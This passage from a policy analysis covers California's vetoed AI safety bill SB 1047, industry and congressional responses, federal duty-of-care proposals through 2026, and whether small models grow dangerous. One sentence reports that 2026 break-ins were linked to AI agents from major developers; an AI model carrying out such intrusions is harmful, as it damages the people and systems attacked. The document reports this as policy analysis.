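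Meta kept some of its models out of Europe for longer. In July 2024 it said it would not give the EU its upcoming Llama models that handled both images and text, and it blamed unpredictable regulation. The licenses for Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025 denied people and companies based in the EU the rights to these models, although Europeans could use products that others had built with them. Meta did release its text-only models there. It launched its Meta AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, after a delay of several months over whether Meta could train on Europeans' public posts.

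These cases show that large companies will sometimes withhold AI products from a market much bigger than California. But the disputes were about privacy and competition, not a duty to prevent catastrophes. The possible fines were also far larger than under SB 1047. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, or $10 billion for a company with $100 billion in revenue. SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation was $100 million for a $1 billion training run.

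The European delays also suggest that if developers could not work out how to comply with a bad law, Californians might get new models a few months late or with some features missing. That would harm them, but much less than losing the industry would.

### What study could settle it?

Counting departures would not be enough to show whether a duty of care drives companies away, because there are too few frontier developers. Suppose a state imposed the duty on eight of them and none left. If each had the same independent chance *q* of leaving, the chance that all eight would stay is (1 − *q*)^8, which is above 5% as long as *q* is below about 31%. So even if none left, each developer could have had almost a one-in-three chance of leaving.

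Researchers would learn more by tracking jobs, research teams and product releases, because there are many more of them. They could start with developers that have offices both in a state with a duty of care and in states without one. Changes at smaller AI companies in the same places would show the effect of taxes, rents and the general state of the industry.

For example, suppose that after California adopted a duty of care, research jobs there grew by 20% at covered developers and 30% at smaller AI companies, while in other states they grew by 40% and 35%, respectively. Job growth at covered developers was 10 percentage points lower than at smaller companies in California and 5 points higher elsewhere, so the estimate would be that the duty reduced covered developers' job growth by 15 points. A tax or a rise in rents that slowed both groups equally in California would not affect this estimate.

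| What researchers could follow | What would suggest flight | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs at covered developers | Slower growth in California than at the same companies' other offices | A merger, or a new office opened for other reasons |
| New AI companies whose founders came from frontier developers | More of them starting outside California | Taxes, housing costs, remote work |
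| Release dates in each state | Models reaching Californians later | Privacy or consumer laws |
| Spending on training runs | A cluster of runs just below the threshold | Cheaper chips or better training methods |
| Access for startups in biology and cybersecurity | Developers refusing these customers after the duty starts | Developers' own safety policies |

The researchers would need to record these figures for at least a year or two before the duty began, since companies may react as soon as a bill looks likely to pass. They would also need several years of data afterwards, because effects can change over time. The rural gains in the malpractice studies took six years or more to appear, while the European investment losses were largest in the first six months.

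Such a study would still miss research that developers abandoned everywhere. If a company responded to California's law by canceling a project in both San Francisco and Austin, jobs would fall equally in both places and the comparison would not detect the loss. To detect it, researchers would have to compare American developers with foreign ones that did not sell in California, much as Galasso and Luo did with foreign implant makers.

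## Should Congress set the duty instead of the states?

Many opponents of SB 1047 said that they wanted AI safety rules from Congress, not from California. A company could sincerely hold this view and still accept every duty in the bill. But in 2024, a company that expected Congress to do nothing could also call for a federal law with little risk of getting one. Members of Congress have since proposed several federal bills, including some with a duty of care, and the companies' responses to them help show how much of their objection was to states setting the rules.

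### The argument in 2024

OpenAI made the most direct case for federal regulation in its letter of August 21, 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that federal policy "rather than a patchwork of state laws" would encourage innovation and help the United States lead on global standards. Kwon also thought that frontier AI mattered too much to national security and American competitiveness for a state to regulate it.

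Wiener answered that the letter did not criticize any provision of the bill. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but it had not done so and he doubted that it would. Kwon did not need to criticize a provision, since he objected to a state setting the rules, whatever they required. But no comparable federal law was close to passing, so a veto would leave developers with voluntary commitments and ordinary negligence law.

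Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had written to Wiener two weeks before OpenAI did. She objected that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring problems such as misinformation and discrimination, and that it relied on standards that did not yet exist. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". That was an exaggeration, since in 2022 Congress had agreed to spend tens of billions of dollars on chipmaking. But it had passed no general law on data privacy or net neutrality, and California had legislated on both.

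On standards, Wiener pointed to detailed draft guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had just published. He argued that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never act.

Nancy Pelosi's argument in her August 16 statement differed from the one in these letters, although the statement is sometimes grouped with them. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and said that many of her colleagues in Congress agreed. She also wanted California to pass AI legislation that could be a model for the country, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the subject to Congress.

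### Can one model satisfy fifty states?

The patchwork objection is that a company may have to satisfy many state laws at once. Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, developed it furthest in testimony to a House subcommittee. Frazier (2025) argued in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* that a laboratory makes one model for the whole country and cannot afford "50 different training runs" that may each last for months. If one state's law changes how the laboratory trains its model, people in the other 49 states also get the changed model, or wait longer for it, even though they cannot vote for the legislators responsible.

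In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier argues that states should be able to regulate how people use AI within their borders, but that the federal government should regulate the development of frontier models. He thinks states should not regulate that development even if Congress does nothing.

Some state laws could force developers to train separate models for different states, but SB 1047 would not have. If one state banned medical records from training data and another required them, no single model could comply with both laws. SB 1047 would have required planning, testing and reasonable safeguards, and a developer that took enough care to satisfy the strictest state would usually satisfy the others. Car makers already sell the same car in states with separate negligence laws. If states require different behavior from a finished model, a developer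 can often change its filters by location without retraining it.

Paperwork is a more realistic cost. If 20 states each required a separate annual audit at $2 million, a developer would pay $40 million a year for largely the same check. States could avoid most of this by accepting each other's audits, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for common standards that would let them do so. Differing deadlines for reporting incidents are also a nuisance, but a company can meet them all by following the shortest one.

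Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also warned in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources "especially at start-ups and small companies". This is a good argument against state laws that apply to every company using AI, but a weak one against laws limited to the largest developers, as SB 1047 was.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) said that the worry about a patchwork of state laws "bears little resemblance to reality", because the states that had acted were in effect setting national standards. The state laws on frontier safety are similar so far, but none of them imposes a general duty of reasonable care. Courts in different states might interpret such a duty differently. One court might find it unreasonable to release a model that another would accept, and the developer would then have to follow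 the stricter ruling or withhold the model from the state that issued it.

Frazier's point about voters is still serious. A rule in a state with about an eighth of the country's people could delay a medical tool for everyone else. But the harm from a weak rule also crosses borders. If a model developed in Texas helped someone release a virus, Californians would fall ill despite having no say in Texas law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks "don't stop at state lines". This is a reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't mean states should wait if Congress fails to.

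The best argument for federal rules is that the federal government has expertise the states lack. To test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, evaluators may need classified information that California's attorney general does not have. OpenAI's blueprint lists access to such intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers among the federal government's advantages. Under a state duty of care, a court could have considered whether a developer had given its model to federal testers and acted on the results, but the state could not have done the testing itself.

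### Could California regulate a national product?

The US Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts also read it as limiting what states can do when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine mainly stops states from favoring their own businesses. SB 1047 did not do that, and its duties would have fallen heavily on California companies.

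A state law that treats local and outside businesses alike can still fail a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, though the grower already packed them 31 miles away in California. To comply, the grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. Arizona mainly wanted good melons grown in the state to carry its name. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower and held that a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

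The most important recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm is. Since the state imports nearly all its pork, most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that California was effectively regulating farms in other states. The Supreme Court held that this did not automatically make the law unconstitutional. It also rejected their claim under *Pike*, by 5 votes to 4.

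California could have cited *Ross* to defend SB 1047. The ruling allowed the state to set conditions on out-of-state pork sold to Californians, which gives it a good case for setting conditions on out-of-state AI models that Californians use. Protecting residents from blackouts and biological attacks is also at least as strong a public interest as the treatment of pigs.

Frazier answers that "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained to meet one state's rules will differ from a model trained to meet another's. Farmers can also build larger pens for some pigs and sell only their pork in California. A developer cannot easily train a Californian version of a frontier model, so a delay imposed by California could become a national one. The difference is real, but Frazier goes too far in saying that *Ross* does not permit such rules, because the Supreme Court did not decide anything about products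 that companies can't divide by state. A developer could also stop serving California and continue elsewhere, though this would be expensive.

The justices' separate opinions gave developers some hope. Six wanted to keep the balancing test in some form. Five thought the pork producers had plausibly described a substantial burden, although one of the five, Justice Barrett, believed judges had no way to weigh it against the moral benefit of treating pigs better.

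Judges would have had a similar difficulty with SB 1047. Suppose the bill had cost developers $100 million a year and reduced the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster in California by 0.3 percentage points. Its expected benefit would have been $150 million a year, more than its cost. If it had reduced the chance by only 0.01 points, the benefit would have been $5 million, a twentieth of the cost. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to tell these cases apart, which would have helped California, because a challenger has to show that the burden is *clearly* excessive.

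The bill's most vulnerable part was its definition of a developer, which did not mention California. *Ross* left open challenges to laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. A court would probably have avoided the problem by reading the bill to apply only within California.

### What has Congress considered since the veto?

Congress can settle the constitutional dispute by either preempting state laws or expressly allowing them. Its first major attempt was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Senators tied it to federal money for broadband, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

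The US Chamber of Commerce had strongly supported the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The Chamber argued that conflicting state and local rules would hurt small businesses most.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The order also threatened some of the states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, but this one also asked for a proposal that Congress could pass. The White House published that proposal in March 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it called for preemption but no new federal regulator.

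Later proposals offered more in place of state law. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, circulated a draft that month with a federal duty of care. It would require developers to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms, as Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* explains, and would let injured people sue. The draft is broader than SB 1047, which dealt only with catastrophes and gave the public no new right to sue. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would preempt some state AI rules but let states provide stronger protections than the federal law.

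Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. It would require the largest developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits. These developers would also have to hire licensed private organizations to judge whether the developers had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. The draft would raise the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, from $15 million to $100 million a year.

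In return, the draft would preempt for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says states could still regulate the deployment, distribution and use of models, and people could still bring product liability and other common-law claims. On that description, the draft would have displaced the duties SB 1047 placed on developers before training, but perhaps not its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

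The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption and introduced the revised bill on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's office said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would create "a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk".

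The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quotes Nathan Calvin, who had worked to pass SB 1047. He thought the new version was meaningfully better but said that important issues remained. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more critical. It pointed out that preemption would start immediately and never expire, while the market of private organizations meant to check developers would take years to set up. It also objected that a developer would still decide for itself whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed the risks. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general challenge that decision in court.

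In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill with a federal version of SB 1047's central duty. It would require companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the government could also block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. That would have gone further than SB 1047, under which the state would have needed a court order to stop a release.

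Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", so the old complaint about vagueness applies to this plan too.

| Proposal | What it would require of developers | What would happen to state laws |
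|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nothing | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI laws |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm | Some preemption; stronger protections allowed |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety plans, audits, outside checks on risk | Three-year preemption of laws on model development |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Much the same, with changes to auditing and reporting | Narrower preemption with no end date |
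| Senate talks, September 2026 | Reasonable precautions against catastrophe; possible blocking of releases | Preemption for certain risks, such as biological weapons |

Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that without a bipartisan agreement, any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

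### Would the companies accept a federal duty of care?

An opponent of SB 1047 that objected only to state action should be willing to accept a similar duty from Congress. If a company refused, that would suggest that moving the duty to Congress would not have satisfied it. Its objection to state action could still be sincere, since a company can want federal rules and still think a particular rule is bad.

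OpenAI comes closer to passing this test than its 2024 letter might suggest. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to require risk evaluations, safeguards, annual audits, incident reports, security against theft of model weights, and whistleblower protections. SB 1047 had all of these in some form. OpenAI also wants companies to face enforceable consequences for neglecting their safety obligations.

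However, the blueprint would not create a general duty of reasonable care, and it would preempt state laws on the same risks. CAISI would test the most capable models before release but could not block them. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, noted that the testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It also found liability the least clear part of OpenAI's plan.

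On September 9, two days before Reuters reported the Senate plan, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and said Congress should act before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised to keep supporting state laws in the meantime and endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. He attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also wanted laboratories to start writing voluntary standards together without waiting for the government. He expected to support federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not mention a duty of care.

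OpenAI's record on safe harbors is less consistent. In April 2026 it backed Illinois bill SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for a catastrophe if they had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". A merely careless developer could have escaped liability, which a duty of reasonable care is meant to prevent. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer, testifying for the bill, argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill took a markedly weak approach to corporate liability.

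By June, OpenAI's blueprint opposed "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms. That is a welcome change, though the word "blanket" leaves room for narrower safe harbors.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a much stronger federal regime that same month. It argued that Congress should preempt state law only if it passed rules at least as strong as the strongest measures the company proposed, and only for the functions the federal law took over. Injured people could still sue under state law. Complying with federal rules would not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or even a presumption that it had been careful. Dean Ball's proposal, by contrast, would have protected certified developers from many lawsuits.

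Some of the enforcement options Anthropic listed in its federal plan would work much like a duty of care, though it did not use that term. An agency could seek fines when a company deployed a model with "inadequately mitigated risks", or bar the company from deploying more models until it had fixed the problem. To guard against abuse, the agency might have to sue instead of imposing these penalties itself. Anthropic's position had changed a lot since July 2024, when it asked California to drop most penalties that applied before harm occurred. It still wanted 15 days to report serious incidents.

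The two companies differ more at the state level. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months and let the attorney general seek penalties in court. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those provisions. This fits OpenAI's stated view that all states should adopt the same few requirements, but it also means the common standard would be weak until Congress acts.

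Andreessen Horowitz fails the test most clearly. Its federal roadmap asked Congress to punish harmful uses of AI and said that "AI should not serve as a liability shield." Its examples, a person who commits fraud with AI and a company whose AI tool discriminates in hiring, concern people who use AI, not the developer of a model that a stranger misuses. The firm would also let states enforce their own laws against harmful uses, according to The Daily Upside. This focus on use is consistent with its 2024 letter to Wiener, which opposed any regulation of model development. The firm's objection would also apply to a federal duty of care for developers.

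The proposals the trade groups supported suggest that many of them wanted fewer rules as well as more uniform ones. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a framework for limiting state regulation and a bill, the SANDBOX Act, that would let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and NetChoice, which had all opposed SB 1047, as well as TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce.

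The Chamber had already backed the ten-year moratorium, which set no deadline for a federal replacement to take effect. Ten years is a long time in AI, even if supporters could say that a moratorium would give Congress time to write good rules.

TechNet, which represents technology executives, has since been more open to federal requirements. It welcomed the Obernolte–Trahan draft as a way to start a discussion of "clear national rules" and avoid conflicting state ones. When the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, TechNet repeated that the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks. Requirements for audits and testing are easier for a trade group to accept than an open-ended duty, because its members know in advance what they would have to do.

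No company or trade group is known to have publicly accepted or rejected the Senate's duty of care. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had published no text by mid-September. A company could reasonably wait to see the text, but companies have been much slower to endorse the duty than they were to endorse preemption in 2025, which they did readily before anyone had written the federal rules that were supposed to replace state law.

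### Prospects in the new Congress

Congress had not passed a frontier AI safety law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to House committees in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending there. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which would give her far more influence over any new version of the Senate plan. In October she published her own framework for catastrophic risks. The same day, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The industry would probably find that draft harder to accept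 than SB 1047.

A Democratic majority makes a strong federal duty easier to propose, but passing one would still take Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI because existing powers were enough. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of both houses. Preemption gives the two parties something to trade, since Republicans and many companies want a single national standard and Democrats want stronger duties. But if Congress preempted state laws at once and the federal duty took effect only after years of rulemaking, developers would have less to comply with in the meantime than they do now.

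## Why did Governor Newsom veto the bill?

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out AI models by their size and cost rather than by how dangerous they were. Many of the bill's supporters did not believe him. Opponents had argued all summer that the bill would crush small companies, but Newsom objected that it exempted small models.

Newsom (2024) opened his message to the Senate by noting that California has a large share of the leading AI companies. The bill's sponsors used the same fact to criticize the veto that day, arguing that with so many of the companies in one state, it set back responsible AI development around the world (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

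### Is size a good test of danger?

Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, while smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on its "actual risks regardless of these factors".

Nobody knows a model's risks until someone tests it, so lawmakers have to decide which developers must test without knowing which models are dangerous. Hugging Face alone hosted about a million models in September 2024. At a hypothetical $100,000 for each serious evaluation, testing them all would have cost $100 billion. A size threshold focuses required testing on the few models most likely to have abilities that no earlier model had.

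Exempting small models also spares small developers, as the bill's critics had demanded. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quoted on the blog thezvi, said that keeping barriers to entry low for startups was one of the "very good reasons" to treat the most expensive models differently. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the exemption for small models was a proxy for exempting small companies. Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" to dominate instead of big tech, although he had just objected in his veto message that the bill ignored smaller models.

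Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms don't really conflict, because Newsom thought size was a poor test of risk that could miss dangerous small models and burden harmless large ones. He had also just signed the training data disclosure law that xAI later challenged, which has no exemption for small companies. This makes his complaint that the bill was too narrow a little more believable than his critics allowed.

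That does not mean California was better off with no test at all. Michael Cohen, another critic of the veto whom Zvi quotes, suggested starting with the bigger models and extending the rules later. A false sense of security does harm only if it makes people neglect other dangers. There was little sign of such neglect in Sacramento, where Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in 30 days.

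Newsom's point is stronger against the bill's dollar limit. Dean Ball estimated that AI capabilities become about ten times cheaper within a year. If he is right, a dangerous ability that first appears in a $300 million model would require only a $100 million model about six months later. Newcomers could then build it without being subject to any of the bill's safety duties, unless the legislature lowered the limit.

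### Does it matter where a model is used?

Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it instead applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Reporters covering the veto contrasted small models that help run electrical grids with large ones that handle customer service.

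Zvi answered that the bill dealt only with whether a model was safe to release and did not restrict its functions. He added that people can quickly turn a general-purpose model to almost any use. The Carnegie Endowment reported that supporters also argued other bills could address other risks. The table compares the two approaches using hypothetical models.

| Model and use | SB 1047 | A law based on use |
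|---|---|---|
| A $300 million model answers customers' questions | Full safety duties for the developer | Few duties or none |
| A criminal uses the same model to plan a cyberattack | Full safety duties for the developer | Binds the criminal, who ignores it |
| A $5 million model helps run an electrical grid | No safety duties | Duties for the electricity company |
| A $5 million model designs viruses | No safety duties | Depends on whether lawmakers thought of this use |

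Newsom was right about the third row, and a state could sensibly have both kinds of law. But a law based on use would do the least about deliberate attacks, which were the main reason for SB 1047.

Ball, who had opposed the bill, also disliked the alternative, citing Newsom's order requiring companies bidding for state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, predicted that opponents would regret turning down a narrow bill if the next one covered every AI model.

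### Did the bill lack evidence?

Newsom also refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain what such an analysis would contain, but presumably it would measure how models' abilities grow over time and with more computing power, and use the trend to estimate when they might become dangerous. His better examples of evidence-based work were the US AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks and the studies of California's critical infrastructure that he had ordered in 2023.

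Wiener called any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd", because some of the leading minds in AI had helped to write it. But their involvement is not empirical evidence, and he cited none in his statement. He could have argued that the bill would have produced the data Newsom wanted by requiring developers to test their models and record the results. Zvi made a similar point when he asked why the governor wanted to restrict uses without finding out what models could do. The bill would also have required developers to consider guidance from the AI Safety Institute's parent agency.

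Wiener said he would have welcomed these criticisms from the governor's office while there was still time to amend the bill. Newsom did sometimes negotiate over bills. When he vetoed a bill on driverless trucks that same weekend, he wrote that he had offered several amendments without success, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

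### How much of the industry's case did Newsom adopt?

Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings resembles Fei-Fei Li's and Andrew Ng's. He also shared the general worry about innovation, but mentioned it only briefly in his veto message.

Newsom left out most of the industry's other objections. He did not call the reasonable care standard vague, mention open-weight models, object to the bill's liability provisions or predict that companies would leave California. He argued almost the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz on the bill's thresholds, which the firm had warned would soon cover startups.

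Newsom rejected the claim that there was "no problem here to solve", a view close to NetChoice's position that the harms were theoretical. He also disagreed with those who, like OpenAI the month before, argued that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." The central requirement of the bill he vetoed was that developers adopt such protocols. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took Newsom at his word and welcomed his interest in working out the right rules.

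Opponents celebrated the veto for reasons Newsom had barely mentioned. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, thanked Newsom for siding with "California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute" (Roll Call, 2024).

### Lobbying and politics

Newsom's public remarks that September were closer to the industry's arguments than his veto message was. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said on September 17 at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical". Fortune (2024) quoted him as worrying about a chilling effect "particularly in the open source community". He did not include that concern in his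 veto message twelve days later.

On Polymarket, a prediction market, the bill's chances fell from 46% to 20% that day, but the share prices of large AI companies hardly moved. They hardly moved after the veto either, and Zvi concluded that investors did not expect the bill to affect the industry substantially. The share prices are weak evidence for this, because a substantial effect could have been lost in normal daily price changes. If the bill would have cut the chipmaker Nvidia's value by 5%, a drop of 26 percentage points in the bill's chances should have raised Nvidia's shares by about 1.3%, and they often moved by more than that in a day. The lack of movement does count against the more extreme predictions of harm to the industry.

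Newsom admitted he was torn. He recalled standing backstage at an AI conference while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he said the outcome of such bills depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are.

Opponents had good access to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of the governor, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. The investor Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied hard against the bill, had given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, though this covered dozens of other policies too. Opponents outnumbered supporters by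 more than three to one in a Senate analysis, Pluribus News reported.

Supporters of the bill also campaigned. More than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it, and its sponsors counted over 4,000 calls to his office in September.

The other explanations are mostly speculation about motives. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) quoted Catie Stewart, a former Wiener employee, who thought anyone considering a run for president would be afraid to anger technology donors. The investor Kim-Mai Cutler pointed to the state budget, because the industry's booms and busts cause the largest swings in California's income tax revenue. A governor could reasonably worry about that without owing anyone a favor. Many observers also thought Pelosi opposed the bill to weaken Wiener, who might compete with her daughter for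 Pelosi's seat in Congress. A commentary in The Guardian called Pelosi's statement the probable "death knell" for the bill, but did not show that it had changed Newsom's mind.

Newsom had also defied the technology industry before. That year he signed a bill to limit addictive social media feeds for children, over the opposition of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. He had earlier signed another children's law that NetChoice sued to block. His remarks on September 17 are the best evidence of his motives, and they suggest that competitiveness mattered more to him than his veto message implies.

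Supporters would have needed two thirds of both houses to override the veto. They had enough votes in the Senate, but the Assembly had passed the bill with 48 votes, six short of the 54 required. Gary Marcus told KQED that amendments had left the bill mainly symbolic, though he thought the veto sent Silicon Valley a bad signal.

### Did smaller models become as dangerous?

Smaller models have improved quickly, as Newsom expected. In December 2025 DeepSeek released a version of its V3.2 model that reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. No general-purpose model of any size could do this when Newsom wrote his veto message.

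DeepSeek built V3.2 on its earlier V3 model, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. Even if later training had doubled that figure, V3.2 would have been far below the threshold.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make small models more capable. On the day of the veto, the AI researcher Ashwinee Panda predicted that distillation would spread dangerous capabilities to small models. SB 1047 would probably not have made the stronger model's developer responsible for a distilled model, because it is not a copy of the stronger one.

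Biology provides a more worrying example than mathematics. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA and released in February 2025, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train. That September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, and Evo's developers had kept the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. A less careful group could include those genomes and still stay far below SB 1047's thresholds.

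Some of the evidence goes against Newsom. OpenAI's inexpensive gpt-oss stayed below the company's "High" risk level even when deliberately modified. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) linked the break-ins that alarmed the public in 2026 to agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers.

A general-purpose ability therefore seems likely to appear first in the largest models, but a year or two later, size is a poor guide to which models have it. Size is a worse guide for specialized models like Evo, which can be the first to do something dangerous despite costing a fraction as much as the largest models.

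### Why did Newsom accept the same threshold in 2025?

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they do not cover a startup with a dangerous small model. If the reasoning in the veto message is right, this law could also give the public a false sense of security.

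Newsom does not appear to have explained the change publicly. When he signed the law, he said it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive. Li and the other leaders of the expert group he appointed after the veto addressed the question more directly. They concluded that computing power was the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but that it usually worked best alongside other measures.

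SB 53 partly follows that advice. Besides the revenue test, it counts computing power used in later training, which makes it harder for a developer to stay under the limit by shifting work past the initial run. A state department must also review the definitions every year and recommend changes. These provisions still don't cover small models like Evo 2. But SB 53 does not impose a general duty of care, so a badly placed threshold burdens the companies above it less than it would have under SB 1047.

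In September 2026 Newsom returned to some of the ideas he had vetoed. He ordered state agencies to recommend ways of requiring outside evaluations and a "kill switch", but the order did not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The proposed shutoff was for frontier models, the most advanced systems, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

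His administration published its recommendations that November. They included letting state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they considered dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to ask a court for such an order.

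## Why did the laws that followed leave the duty of care out?

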